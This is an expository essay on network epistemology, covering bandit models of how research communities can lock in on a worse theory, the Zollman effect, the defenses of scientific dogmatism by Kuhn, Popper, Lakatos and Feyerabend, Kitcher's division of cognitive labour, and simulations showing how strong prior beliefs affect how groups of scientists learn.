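# Stubborn scientists and the survival of rival theories: strong priors, holdouts and slow updating in models of research communities

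## How a research community can abandon the better theory

Scientists working on the same problem often disagree about which theory or method deserves their effort, and they settle this largely by watching each other's results. Since the late 1990s, economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of this process. Their field, network epistemology, studies how the pattern of communication in a group affects what its members come to believe. In some of its best-known models, a community whose members share everything they find can drop the better of two theories after a run of bad luck and never return to it. Philosophers of science normally consider stubbornness a fault, but they have taken an interest in it because stubborn researchers might save the community from this mistake.

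### The two-armed bandit

A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine, and a two-armed bandit is a choice between two options whose success rates one can learn only by trying them. A gambler wants to play the better machine as often as possible, but has to spend coins on both to find out which it is. Playing the machine that looks best so far is called exploitation, and trying the other one to learn more about it is called exploration. A gambler who stops exploring early may stick with the wrong machine, but exploring for too long wastes money. Statisticians took up the problem in the 1950s with medical trials in mind, since a doctor testing a new drug wants to learn how well it works while still giving today's patient the better treatment.

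In models of science, the two arms stand for rival theories or methods, and a success is an application that works, such as a treatment that cures a patient. The philosopher Kevin Zollman brought the set-up into the philosophy of science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), adapting a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

Each simulated researcher needs a belief about a theory's success rate and a rule for revising it. Models often represent the belief as a beta distribution, a curve over all possible rates from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. One can read α as a count of successes and β as a count of failures. The researcher's best estimate of the success rate is the mean, α/(α+β). After n new trials with s successes, α becomes α+s and β becomes β+n−s. For example, a researcher who starts with α = 3 and β = 1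 expects the theory to succeed 75% of the time. If she sees four successes in ten trials, both numbers become 7 and her estimate drops to 50%. The sum α+β measures how much evidence the belief is equivalent to.

In every round, each researcher works on whichever theory she estimates to be better, runs a batch of trials, and updates on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. Nobody tests a theory that looks worse just to learn about it. One reason to assume this is that present success helps a scientist's career. Another is that exploration is a public good, as Zollman points out in *Beliefs and Social Networks*. One person does the less promising work, and everyone who reads the results benefits. A researcher who can read her colleagues' papers therefore has some reason to leave that work to them.

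Who sees whose results depends on the network. In a cycle, researchers form a ring and each sees only her two neighbours' results. A wheel adds one person at the hub of the ring, who exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone else's results. With ten people, a cycle has ten links and a complete network has 45.

### Lock-in

A single researcher can settle on the worse theory without making any mistake in her reasoning. Suppose she starts with α = 1 and β = 3 for theory 1, and α = 3 and β = 1 for theory 2, so she estimates their success rates at 0.25 and 0.75. Theory 2 does succeed 75% of the time, but theory 1 succeeds 80% of the time. She works on theory 2 because it looks better. After 1,000 trials and 750 successes, her estimate for theory 2 is still 0.75, and her estimate for theory 1 is still 0.25 because she has never tested it. If she updates after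 every trial, the soonest she could switch to theory 1 is after nine failures in a row at the very start, which has a probability of about 1 in 260,000.

A group is safer than this because its members start with different beliefs, and some will probably try each theory. It can still fail if the trials give misleading results. Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, an old treatment whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. Only tests of the new treatment give information about it. Only C and D think it is more likely than not to be better, so they test it. The new treatment is better, but both experiments come out slightly against it, with results that have a probability of 0.4 if it is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

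| Researcher | Starting belief that the new treatment is better | Belief after seeing both experiments | Belief after seeing only her own experiment, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

After they share their results, all four are below 0.5. All four now use the old treatment, so no further evidence about the new one arrives and they never return to it. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, so this is not rare.

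Lock-in occurs when everyone in a research community works on the worse theory, so no one produces new results about the better one. Gastroenterologists came close to this in the 1950s, when most of them gave up the bacterial explanation of peptic ulcers.

Luck matters more when the two theories are harder to tell apart, and in the usual simulations they are very hard to tell apart. The true success rates are 0.5 and 0.499, and each researcher runs 1,000 trials a round, so the better theory yields 500 successes on average and the worse one 499. But the standard error of a success rate measured over 1,000 trials is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 0.016, which is about sixteen times the gap between the theories. With one researcher on each theory, the one with the worse theory will report more successes in about 47 rounds out of 100. The standard error of the difference would shrink to the size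 of the gap only after half a million trials on each theory.

The starting beliefs offer little protection. In these simulations α and β each begin between 0 and 4, so a belief counts for at most eight trials, and a single round of data outweighs it. In a complete network everyone has then seen the same thousands of trials, so their estimates are nearly the same and they usually all choose the same theory for the next round.

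If the scientists choose the worse theory, their estimate of it settles near its true rate of 0.499 as results accumulate, while their estimate of the better theory stays at whatever value it happened to reach. They will eventually return to the better theory if that value is 0.505, but very probably never will if it is 0.49.

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proved that a community can abandon the better option, so the result is not limited to particular simulations. In the paper's model, agents arrive one at a time, see the complete record of everyone before them, and choose once. The proof combines two independent chance events. The early trials of the better option go badly, and the worse option's average never afterwards falls that low. Each event has some positive probability however many agents follow, so there is a positive probability that no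 one ever picks the better option again.

If agents simply go by the averages and the options are close enough together, the probability that the community abandons the better theory is at least some constant times 1/√N, where N is the number of initial trials of each option that everyone can see. Quadrupling the early data only halves this lower bound. The theorem extends to agents with beta beliefs. It doesn't specify the constant, so it shows that the risk is real but not how large it is in any given field.

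### Why fewer links can help

Bala and Goyal had already found that more communication can hurt in infinite populations. If researchers are arranged in an infinite line and see only their immediate neighbours' results, they are certain to find the better option under mild assumptions about their starting beliefs. If everybody also sees the results of a small "royal family", the community can fail to find it.

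Zollman tested whether something similar happens in groups of realistic size. He gave simulated researchers random starting beliefs, made the new method the better one, and ran each group until everyone had abandoned it or everyone was more than 99.99% sure of it. Over 10,000 runs for each network and size, the cycle settled on the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The complete network was the fastest and the cycle the slowest. He then examined every possible network of three to six researchers. Among the six-person networks, the best single predictor of success was the share of possible links that were present, and networks with fewer links succeeded more often. Inequality in the number of links had no such effect, so the wheel seems to do worse than the cycle because of the amount of communication rather than the prominence of the person at the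 hub.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) gave this result its name, the Zollman effect. Sparsely connected communities agree on the better theory more often than fully connected ones, but they take longer. The paper found a notable benefit only where the problem is hard for the group. In its simulations with 100 researchers, the complete network reached agreement in 20 rounds on average and the cycle in 1,977, while the share of runs ending with the better theory rose only from 99.12% to 100%.

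The table above shows the mechanism. If D had not heard about C's experiment, her belief would have fallen only to 0.56. She would have kept testing the new treatment, and her next batch of results could have corrected the first. In a sparse network, an unlucky result reaches only a few neighbours, and researchers elsewhere keep testing.

Zollman compared complete six-person networks with the most reliable six-person network. After disappointing results for the better method, about four times as many researchers switched methods in the complete network. When only one person was still using the better method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round. The researchers follow the same rule in both networks, but in the complete one, shared information has pulled their beliefs closer to 0.5, where one more bad result is enough to make them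 switch.

The missing links make disagreement last longer. Zollman uses the term "transient diversity" for disagreement that lasts long enough to test rival theories properly and then ends in agreement. The agreement matters too, because a community that splits its effort forever keeps working on the better theory but never settles on it.

The need for transient diversity seems to hold more widely than the finding about networks. Rosenstock and colleagues, who doubt that real communities often show the Zollman effect, accept that this need appears in all the models they examined. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, a review of models and experiments, traces the benefit to causes as different as sparse networks, errors in communication and individual slowness to change, all of which slow the group down. The apparent exceptions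 are mostly problems simple enough to solve by trial and error, or teams whose members have conflicting incentives.

### Where the evidence comes from

All of this assumes that results about a theory come only from the people who work on it. Zollman notes that if scientists were passive observers, evidence about an abandoned theory could still reach them. The same would be true if experiments on the old treatment revealed something about the new one. The community could then recover from its bad luck, because the estimate that had stopped at 0.49 would start changing again.

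Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated agents who observe the world whichever theory they favour. Sixteen fully connected agents weigh two accounts of burning. On the phlogiston theory, a burning body gives off a substance and loses mass; on the oxygen theory, it takes something up and gains mass. The agents first see mass fall and come to favour phlogiston. From round 80 onwards they see it rise, but they stay with phlogiston until the new observations outweigh the support it has built up. Because each agent scores both theories against every observation, the community switches to oxygen late but does not get stuck. The model differs from the bandit in other ways too, so it illustrates Zollman's point rather than testing it.

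However, the observations have to help distinguish between the theories. In another of their simulations, half the agents mainly saw how much gas a burning body absorbs, and the two theories start with the same prediction about this. These agents favoured phlogiston, although the world they were observing fitted the oxygen theory. They still favoured phlogiston when they exchanged predictions with the agents who saw changes in mass, but came to favour oxygen when the groups also exchanged how strongly they supported each theory.

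The bandit model fits medical treatments, laboratory techniques and long research programmes, where researchers can learn how well an approach works only by pursuing it. It fits poorly where two hypotheses make opposite predictions about one measurement, because anyone who takes the measurement learns about both.

Where the model does fit, cutting links is an odd remedy, because it works by keeping useful data from people. Rosenstock and colleagues think it would be better to have more stubborn or more exploratory researchers, since they could keep testing both theories and still read everything. There is good support for exploration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) describes simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman in which complete networks do better than sparse ones when agents occasionally try the option they think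 is worse. Banihashem and colleagues proved a related result about optimists, agents who judge each option by the top of its plausible range and so tend to favor options that have been tested little. Even a small share of optimists keeps the better option being tested until there is enough data for the other agents to adopt it.

Explorers and optimists lean towards whatever lacks evidence, while a stubborn researcher leans towards her own theory. Her persistence helps directly only if that theory happens to be the better one. Can stubborn researchers do in a complete network what missing links do in a sparse one?

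## Dogmatism as a scientific virtue in Popper, Kuhn, Feyerabend and Lakatos

Philosophers of science argued that research needs some stubborn people long before anyone simulated them. *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave 1970) collects the papers of a debate that began at a London conference in 1965. Karl Popper, Thomas Kuhn, Paul Feyerabend and Imre Lakatos disagreed about much in that debate, but all found some use for scientists who do not give up a theory easily. They had different uses in mind. Dogmatism might deepen the work within one theory, give a threatened theory a fair hearing, or spread a community's effort over several rivals.

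### Commitment to one theory

Kuhn made the boldest case for dogmatism in a 1961 lecture, published in 1963 as *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research*. He described "normal science", the everyday work of a field whose members share a paradigm, meaning a theory together with its instruments, methods and model solutions. They solve puzzles, such as how to measure a constant more precisely, extend an equation to a new case, or close the gap between a prediction and an observation.

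Kuhn's argument, which he also makes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), has roughly three premises. First, no theory fits all the known facts, so a scientist who dropped theories whenever they failed would have none left. Second, finding out what a theory can do takes years of work on problems that look trivial to outsiders, and people put in those years only if they are confident that the problems have solutions. Third, this work gives scientists such exact expectations that they notice when observations don't match them. Kuhn concluded that a field learns more if its members take their theory for granted most of the time, and that this is also a good way to discover where the theory fails.

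The moon's orbit is one of his examples. For about sixty years after Newton published his law of gravitation, nobody could derive the orbit correctly from it, and some people proposed changing the law. In 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the calculations had been wrong.

Kuhn thought that the resistance should end in a crisis, when even the best people in the field cannot resolve a growing number of serious failures and a better theory is available. Even then, he did not expect everyone to yield. Lifelong resistance from scientists with careers in the older tradition, he wrote, "is not a violation of scientific standards". Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, complains that this leaves it vague what counts as serious trouble, who decides, and how long to wait.

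Kuhn's argument also probably does not require dogmatic people. Schindler argues in *Normal Science* that normal scientists have ordinary good reasons for their commitment, since their theory has solved many problems and they know of no better one. On this reading, the dogmatism is in the training of students, who accept theories on the authority of their textbooks. Kuhn himself seems to have regretted the word, since he never applied it to normal science in *Structure* and later forbade reprints of the 1963 paper. Rowbottom adds that a scientist can work on a paradigm's puzzles without believing in the paradigm, by asking what would follow if it were right. After Kuhn, Larry Laudan distinguished more generally between pursuing a theory and accepting it.

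On either reading, Kuhn's normal scientists all back the same theory. If it is the worse of two, their commitment helps to keep them from switching. Kuhn relied on accumulating failures to change their minds, and this can work when the failures are easy to see. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, decades before Einstein explained why. In the bandit model, though, a theory that succeeds 499 times in 1,000 never causes a crisis, because scientists can't infer from that figure that the neglected rival would have succeeded 500 times.

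### A fair hearing for a threatened theory

Popper defended some dogmatism in science, although he thought scientists should try as hard as they could to overthrow their own theories and pitied Kuhn's normal scientist as a victim of indoctrination. In his reply to Kuhn he wrote that "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play", because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how powerful their theories are. He said he had always stressed this, although Rowbottom found only two earlier places in his published work where he did. In *The Rationality of Scientific Revolutions*, a lecture he gave in 1973 and published in 1975, Popper called for "a limited amount of dogmatism". He argued that unless somebody fights for the old theories, nobody has to show what the competing theories can explain. He even thought that revolutionary progress would become impossible if individual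 scientists were ever impartial and detached.

The reasoning starts from the physicist Pierre Duhem's point that a prediction never follows from a theory alone, but also depends on auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how an instrument works. A failed prediction therefore shows that the theory or an assumption is wrong, but not which. A new theory may also be nearly right while its details still need correction. People who drop a theory at its first failure will therefore sometimes drop one that was close to the truth, so someone should defend it long enough to find out whether it is.

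This is closer to what the bandit community needs, which is someone who keeps testing the better treatment after a run of bad luck. But Popper's defender need not be dogmatic in any strong sense. As Rowbottom points out, an open-minded scientist can follow the rule "do not accept a refutation too quickly", and the delay helps only if the theory was already nearly right. The philosopher Alan Musgrave added in 1974 that holding on to a theory is fruitful if it leads the scientist to improve the theory, but not if she merely sticks to it.

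Popper wanted scientists to stop defending a theory once a rival could account for its successes and did better in tests where the two disagreed. He also condemned intolerant dogmatism, which he saw as a major obstacle to science. But he did not specify how much dogmatism is right. *Popper's Flirt with Dogmatism* objects that without an objective measure of this, nothing stops dogmatism from spreading, and criticism is no longer an uncompromising norm.

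Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, tried to supply a rule. He held that one should judge whole research programmes, which are series of theories that share a "hard core" of assumptions. The hard core of Newton's programme consists of his three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a prediction fails, members of the programme revise the "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses around the core, which they have agreed not to blame.

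Lakatos held that logic never forces scientists to blame a programme's core for a failed prediction, that every programme faces anomalies from the start, and that turning those anomalies into successes takes time. He concluded that protecting the core is rational as long as the revisions keep predicting new facts and some of these predictions come true. He called such a programme progressive. A programme is degenerating if its members only patch it up after each failure.

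One of his cases is the chemist William Prout, who proposed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine's was measured at about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples, and chemists spent much of the century improving their methods of purification without getting rid of the fraction. In the twentieth century, scientists finally discovered that natural chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element with different weights, each close to a whole number. A rule that rejected theories over a single well-measured anomaly would have rejected Prout's, even though it was partly right.

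A scientist can resolve to protect a programme's core for the time being, directing blame elsewhere when predictions fail, while thinking the core has only a fair chance of being true. The difficulty is knowing when to stop. Lakatos thought a programme should give way when it degenerates and a progressive rival explains its successes and more. But a degenerating programme may recover, so he set no deadline, and he later allowed that a scientist may rationally stay with it if she is honest about its poor record. Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, the standard never requires anyone to abandon a programme. If there is a time limit, he argued, the defender can ask why she should not wait a little longer, which is the same argument that justified waiting in the first place.

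### Spreading effort over rival theories

In his contribution to the same volume, Feyerabend proposed combining two principles. The principle of tenacity is to choose the most promising theory and stick with it even when it is in considerable difficulty, because theories can improve and the measurements that count against them may be mistaken. But if it is reasonable to keep a theory despite contrary facts, then facts alone cannot remove it. Feyerabend concluded that science also needs rival theories, which make the old theory's difficulties easier to see and offer a way to solve them. Under his principle of proliferation, scientists should develop alternatives even while the reigning theory is doing well.

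Kuhn placed the competition between theories mainly in periods of crisis. Feyerabend wanted tenacity and proliferation to operate at the same time, and he thought science mostly works this way already. His argument depends on people persisting with different theories, whatever their motives. He named no point at which they must stop. On his account, a theory loses ground when its rivals win people over, and even then somebody may revive it.

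By 1977 Kuhn had an argument for spreading effort across rival theories that does not require anyone to be stubborn. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* he listed five standards that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists can agree on all five and still disagree about a theory, because they weigh or apply the standards differently. Copernicus's astronomy, for example, was simpler than Ptolemy's in the apparatus it needed to explain the general pattern of planetary motion, but computing a planet's position with it took no less work.

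If all scientists used one exact formula to choose between theories, they would all switch at the same moment. With a lenient formula, they would adopt every attractive new theory before supporters of the older one had a chance to respond. With a strict formula, nobody would work on a new theory for long enough to make it good. When judgements vary, some scientists move early and others late, which spreads the community's risk. The disagreement ends, without anyone having to decide when, once one theory is strong enough that nearly everyone's weighting favours it.

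Researchers in the bandit model all use the same exact formula, and in a complete network they also share their data. Zollman's sparse networks give researchers different data. Based on Kuhn's 1977 argument, a modeller might instead give them different formulas.

### Kitcher's division of labour

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher used mathematics to set out the case for spreading effort across theories. He mainly argued that a theory's chance of being right is a poor guide to where one more researcher would be useful, because each person added to a project usually contributes less than the last.

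In a small example with invented numbers, ten researchers each work on either theory A or theory B. Exactly one theory is right, and everyone agrees that A has a 60% chance of being right and B a 40% chance. Each person who works on the right theory has an independent 20% chance of making it succeed. If n people work on A, the chance that somebody succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰⁻ⁿ).

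| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 54% |
| 9 | 1 | 60% |
| 7 | 3 | 67% |
| 6 | 4 | 68% |
| 1 | 9 | 47% |

The tenth person to work on theory A adds less than two percentage points to the community's chances of success, whereas she would add eight as the first person on theory B. But if each researcher wants only to work on the theory that is more likely to be true, all ten choose A. Although each choice is sensible, the group does worse than one in which four people work on B.

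Kitcher wondered whether motives that seem to have no place in science could fix this. His examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, were fame and fortune. Suppose that the first person to succeed gets all the credit, and that everyone on the successful theory is equally likely to be first. With ten people on A, each has a 5.4% chance of the credit, whereas someone who moved to B alone would have 8%. So one person moves, and a second and a third then improve their chances by following. A fourth would reduce their chance from 6.8% to 5.9% by moving, so the movement stops with seven on A and three on B. This is one person away from the best split, and it doesn't require anyone to disagree about the evidence.

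Stubbornness could also produce the split. If four researchers refuse to give up B, the community gets its 68%. However, nothing adjusts the number of stubborn researchers, and nine of them on B would leave the community worse off than if everyone had followed the evidence to A. Ambitious researchers, by contrast, have a reason to leave a crowded theory. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that ambition may draw too much work to futile hypotheses, and that credit may go to the well connected instead of those who were first.

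The benefit also depends on how likely each theory is to be right. If A were 95% likely to be right, the first person to move from A to B would add one percentage point to the community's chance of success through her work on B, but her leaving A would reduce it by about two and a half, so everyone should work on A. On Kitcher's reasoning, the division of labour should end when even one person would contribute less by working on the rival than by working on the leading theory. And if a theory needs a large team before it produces any results, splitting the community may leave both theories with too few people.

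Kitcher's argument concerns how to divide researchers between theories once the theories' chances of success are known, but researchers in the bandit model have to estimate those chances from their own results. After a run of bad luck, they may believe that the better theory has almost no chance, and then ambitious researchers would leave it along with everyone else, though someone who discounts the bad results might stay.

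### Rational groups of stubborn people

If ambition and stubbornness can improve a community's choices, one cannot judge a community by checking whether each member is rational. The philosopher David Hull drew this conclusion in *Science as a Process* (1988), which located the objectivity and rationality of science mainly in its communities. Scientists rarely refute their own favourite hypotheses, but their competitors, who also want credit, are eager to do so. Miriam Solomon later made a related argument using the history of continental drift theory.

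Rowbottom uses the same idea to settle the disagreement between Popper and Kuhn, who he argues both went wrong by asking how every scientist should behave. He imagines two dogmatists with incompatible theories. Each defends her own theory no matter what and attacks the other's, so both theories are vigorously defended and criticised. Every assumption in the community is open to criticism, even though each member has one she would never question. But if everyone took sides like this in the same dispute, it would never end. Some people have to evaluate the exchange and choose a winner, and they can be dogmatists too, as long as their own theory is not at stake.

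Rowbottom suggests that dogmatists may contribute something that variety alone might not. A dogmatist may question an auxiliary hypothesis that a more even-handed colleague would have left unchallenged, and so explore ideas that nobody else would. This is a conjecture about motivation, and curious or well-paid people could do the same. How many dogmatists a community can tolerate is a separate question. The sequel, *Kuhn vs. Popper on criticism and dogmatism in science, part II*, illustrates how one might calculate the balance between imaginative, critical and dogmatic roles. The bandit model offers a more direct test, because one can make a researcher more stubborn just by raising her initial α and β.

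## Strong prior beliefs in a fully connected community

Zollman tested this in 2010. He kept the complete network but gave the researchers starting beliefs that were much harder to change. When those beliefs were strong enough, the complete network went from the least reliable of three networks to the most reliable, while the sparser networks became less reliable.

### The weight and the mean of a belief

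A strong prior is a starting belief with a large weight, α+β, whatever its mean, α/(α+β). After a researcher sees n new trials, her estimate becomes a weighted average of her old estimate, which counts as α+β trials, and the success rate in the new trials, which counts as n.

For example, three researchers all expect a theory to succeed half the time, and all see 8 successes in 12 trials:

| Starting α and β | Weight | Estimate before | Estimate after |
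|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In an example from *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor 2022), three failures in a row lower an estimate of 0.5 to 0.286 if α and β are both 2, but only to 0.499 if they are both 500.

Zollman called beliefs with a large weight "extreme", but they need not be extreme in the everyday sense. A researcher with α and β both at 3,500 thinks that success and failure are equally likely, and it would take a great deal of evidence to change her estimate much. A researcher with α = 1 and β = 99 thinks the theory is nearly hopeless, yet a single batch of 1,000 trials with 500 successes would raise her estimate from 0.01 to 0.46.

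In the simulations, Zollman drew each α and β at random between zero and a maximum, and then raised the maximum. This doesn't change the spread of starting estimates, because multiplying α and β by the same number leaves α/(α+β) unchanged. On average, a third of the estimates lie below 0.4, a third between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third above 0.6. The weight of a belief grows with the maximum and on average equals it, so a typical belief carries the weight of 4 trials when the maximum is 4 and 7,000 trials when it is 7,000.

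Real evidence would hardly ever produce such beliefs. If a theory succeeds half the time, 7,000 trials will give an estimate between 0.488 and 0.512 about 19 times out of 20. A researcher who starts with α = 3,000 and β = 4,000 has an estimate of 0.43, twelve standard deviations from the true value. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman calls such initial opinions "unreasonably" strong.

Ordinary researchers in a complete network also become hard to persuade once they have seen thousands of trials, but by then the shared results have brought their estimates together. Researchers with strong priors are hard to persuade from the start, so their different opinions can persist.

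The weight of a belief can vary independently of its mean only if a theory can have many possible success rates. In the earlier example of the four medical researchers, the new treatment was either better or worse, and each person's belief was a single probability. In such a model, only someone who is nearly certain is slow to change their mind. Each disappointing experiment multiplied the odds that the treatment was better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. Two such experiments lowered D's probability from 0.66 to below 0.5, but it would take twelve to bring someone who started at 0.99 below 0.5.

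### Zollman's experiment

Zollman placed seven researchers on a cycle, a wheel or a complete network. The two theories had the usual success rates of 0.5 and 0.499, and each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. He stopped each simulation after 10,000 rounds and counted it as a success only if all seven had settled on the better theory. He repeated the simulations while raising the maximum for α and β from 4 to several thousand.

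With weak priors, the cycle again did best and the complete network worst, and the results were similar when the maximum was 1,000. At around 3,000, the three networks were almost equally reliable, though all did slightly worse than the cycle had with weak priors. With still stronger priors, the order reversed, and the complete network was by far the best. It had improved, while the sparser networks had become less reliable, mostly because more of their runs ended with the researchers still disagreeing.

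Zollman also measured how varied the researchers' choices were in each round. The measure is zero when all seven work on the same theory and highest when they split four to three. With weak priors, variety disappeared from the complete network almost immediately and lasted longer on the cycle and the wheel. With strong priors (a maximum of 7,000), it lasted much longer in all three networks, but in the complete network it began to fall as results accumulated. Zollman thinks a community needs this temporary variety, which he calls transient diversity.

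Rosenstock and colleagues quote another philosopher, who summarises the work as saying that "stubborn scientists" can help a consensus track the truth. The researchers in this experiment are stubborn only in a narrow sense. They accept every result they see, weight each one by Bayes' rule, and change theories as soon as their estimates favour the rival. None shows inertia, which would mean keeping a theory after that point, and none is a permanent holdout.

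### Why the complete network improves

Suppose that three of the seven researchers start on the better theory and report 1,470 successes in 3,000 trials between them. Luck at least this bad occurs about one time in seven. The other four report 2,010 successes in 4,000 trials of the worse theory. Here is how these reports affect two researchers who both began with an estimate of 0.57 for the better theory and 0.43 for the worse one:

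| | α and β for the better theory | α and β for the worse theory | New estimate for the better theory | New estimate for the worse theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak priors | 4 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 0.490 | 0.502 |
| Strong priors | 4,000 and 3,000 | 3,000 and 4,000 | 0.547 | 0.455 |

When early results happen to favor the worse theory, a researcher with weak priors switches to it, and so do her colleagues if their priors are also weak. A researcher with strong priors keeps testing the better theory, and everyone can read what she finds. She would have persisted just as long if her theory had been the worse one, so she isn't a better judge of the evidence.

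A simpler case shows roughly how much protection the weight provides. Suppose everyone knows that the worse theory succeeds 49.9% of the time, and one researcher tests the better theory alone for as long as she rates it higher. If she starts with α = 4 and β = 3, there is roughly a 90% chance that bad luck will at some point push her estimate below 0.499, and she will then abandon the theory for good. If she starts with 4,000 and 3,000, the chance is less than 2%, because her results would have to fall 507 successes behind what a rate of 0.499 would yield, while on average they move one success further ahead of it each round.

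The weight needed for this protection depends on the gap between the theories. If the gap were ten times as large, roughly a tenth of the weight would be enough. Zollman described a maximum of around 3,000 as a low-risk choice, since the community then does about equally well whatever its network. But that figure applies to theories that differ by one success in a thousand, and scientists don't know in advance how far apart their theories are.

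Strong priors also preserve differences of opinion but do not create them. If all seven researchers start with an estimate of 0.43 for the better theory and 0.57 for the worse one, they all work on the worse theory and are locked in, whether their priors carry the weight of 7 trials or 7,000. Zollman's random draws make such a start rare. All seven begin by rating the better theory below both its rival and 0.499 in only about one run in a thousand.

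In *Learning from Neighbors*, Bala and Goyal (1996) proved a similar result for infinite communities. One round of bad luck for the "royal family" that everyone watches can mislead the whole community if everyone starts out only moderately in favour of the better option.

The danger disappears if starting beliefs vary enough and no one watches more than some fixed number of people. For each way the world might be, and for any degree of certainty short of 100%, someone in the community must be at least that certain that the world is that way. Someone will then be so sure of the better option that bad results will almost certainly never make her abandon it. Her results eventually persuade her neighbours, whose results persuade theirs. Bala and Goyal regard the condition on beliefs as strong, and no finite community can meet it unless some of its members are completely certain.

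### How long a strong prior takes to overcome

The same weight makes researchers who favor the worse theory slow to change their minds. Suppose a researcher starts with α = 3,000 and β = 4,000 for the better theory and knows that the rival succeeds 49.9% of the time. After N trials of the better theory with average luck, her estimate of its success rate is (3,000 + 0.5N)/(7,000 + N), which reaches 0.499 when N is 493,000.

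A prior belief worth 7,000 trials can keep her on the wrong theory for nearly half a million trials. Her prior soon becomes a small part of her total evidence, but the theories are so close together that even a small distortion is enough to mislead her. The first 43,000 trials raise her estimate from 0.43 to 0.49, and she needs another 450,000 to reach 0.499. The number of trials she needs also depends heavily on luck, with a standard deviation of about 350,000.

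She does not test the better theory herself, because she thinks it is worse, so the trials have to come from colleagues whose results she sees:

| Colleagues in contact with her who test the better theory | Where this can happen | Average number of rounds until she switches |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Complete network | 82 |
| 2 | Complete network or cycle | 247 |
| 1 | Complete network or cycle | 493 |
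| 0 | Complete network or cycle | She doesn't switch |

The difference between the networks is larger for the community as a whole. Suppose one person tests the better theory and the other six hold the belief just described. In a complete network, all six see her results and switch to the better theory after about 493 rounds. On a cycle, only her two neighbours see them. Once those two have switched, the next pair see their results and switch after about another 493 rounds, and the last pair take about 493 more, for a total of about 1,480. If the six had started with α = 1,000 and β = 6,000, the complete network would take about 2,490 rounds and the cycle about 7,480.

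These figures still assume that everyone knows the worse theory's success rate. Zollman's researchers have to learn it, and some both overrate it and underrate the better theory. If the first researcher also starts with α = 4,000 and β = 3,000 for the worse theory, and only one of her contacts tests the better one, she needs about 580 rounds in a complete network and 750 on a cycle. She takes longer on the cycle because she sees fewer of the results that would correct her view of the worse theory.

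### Whether strong priors are a substitute for missing links

Strong priors and missing links both slow the loss of diversity. A strong prior reduces the effect of each result on a researcher, and missing links reduce the number of results she sees. In Zollman's simulations, the complete network was still slightly less reliable with a maximum of 3,000 for the priors than the cycle was with a maximum of 4. That gap is much larger than the number of results would suggest. Someone on a cycle sees three sets of results a round, her own included, and someone in a complete network of seven sees seven. If only the number of results and the effect of each one mattered, beliefs with 7/3 of the weight should make the complete network as reliable as the cycle, which means raising the maximum from 4 to about 9.

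So the cycle's advantage probably comes mostly from different people seeing different results. In a complete network with strong priors, everybody sees the same unlucky results but draws different conclusions from them because they started with different opinions. The two remedies therefore suit different communities. On a cycle, researchers who begin with nearly the same views can still come to disagree, whereas strong priors would only keep their views close together. But a community that relies on strong priors does not have to withhold results from anyone, and once the evidence for the better theory is good enough, it reaches all the doubters at once.

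Strong priors and a sparse network can each help a community but harm it when combined. Researchers need enough disagreement to test both theories properly, and beyond that point more disagreement only delays the result. When researchers on a cycle have very strong priors, they need a huge amount of evidence to change their minds and have few colleagues to get it from.

Zollman applied this to research on peptic ulcers. A large 1954 study found no bacteria living in the human stomach, and it turned most gastroenterologists against the bacterial explanation. Zollman suggested that if more of them had been firmly committed to that explanation, they might have looked for bacteria themselves. But he added that a field of committed scientists needs to circulate its results widely so that they can eventually convince the losing side. If the gastroenterologists had been both dogmatic and badly informed,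 he thought, they might still be arguing about ulcers today.

### The limit of 10,000 rounds

Zollman's simulations show that disagreement often lasts longer than 10,000 rounds in a community with both strong priors and few links, but they don't show that it lasts indefinitely, as he concluded. Stopping a simulation early can make temporary disagreement look permanent, as Gabriel and O'Connor point out about their own model, in which researchers are more likely to accept results that fit their beliefs.

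The disagreement must eventually end. Bala and Goyal proved that if a chain of contacts links everyone in a community, two options with different average payoffs cannot both survive in the long run. Their proof assumes finitely many possible states of the world, but the main idea also works for beta beliefs. If two neighbours worked on different theories forever, each would see endless results about both. However strong their priors were, their estimates would approach 0.5 and 0.499, and the scientist with the worse theory would switch. The same reasoning applies to that scientist's other neighbours, and so on through the network.

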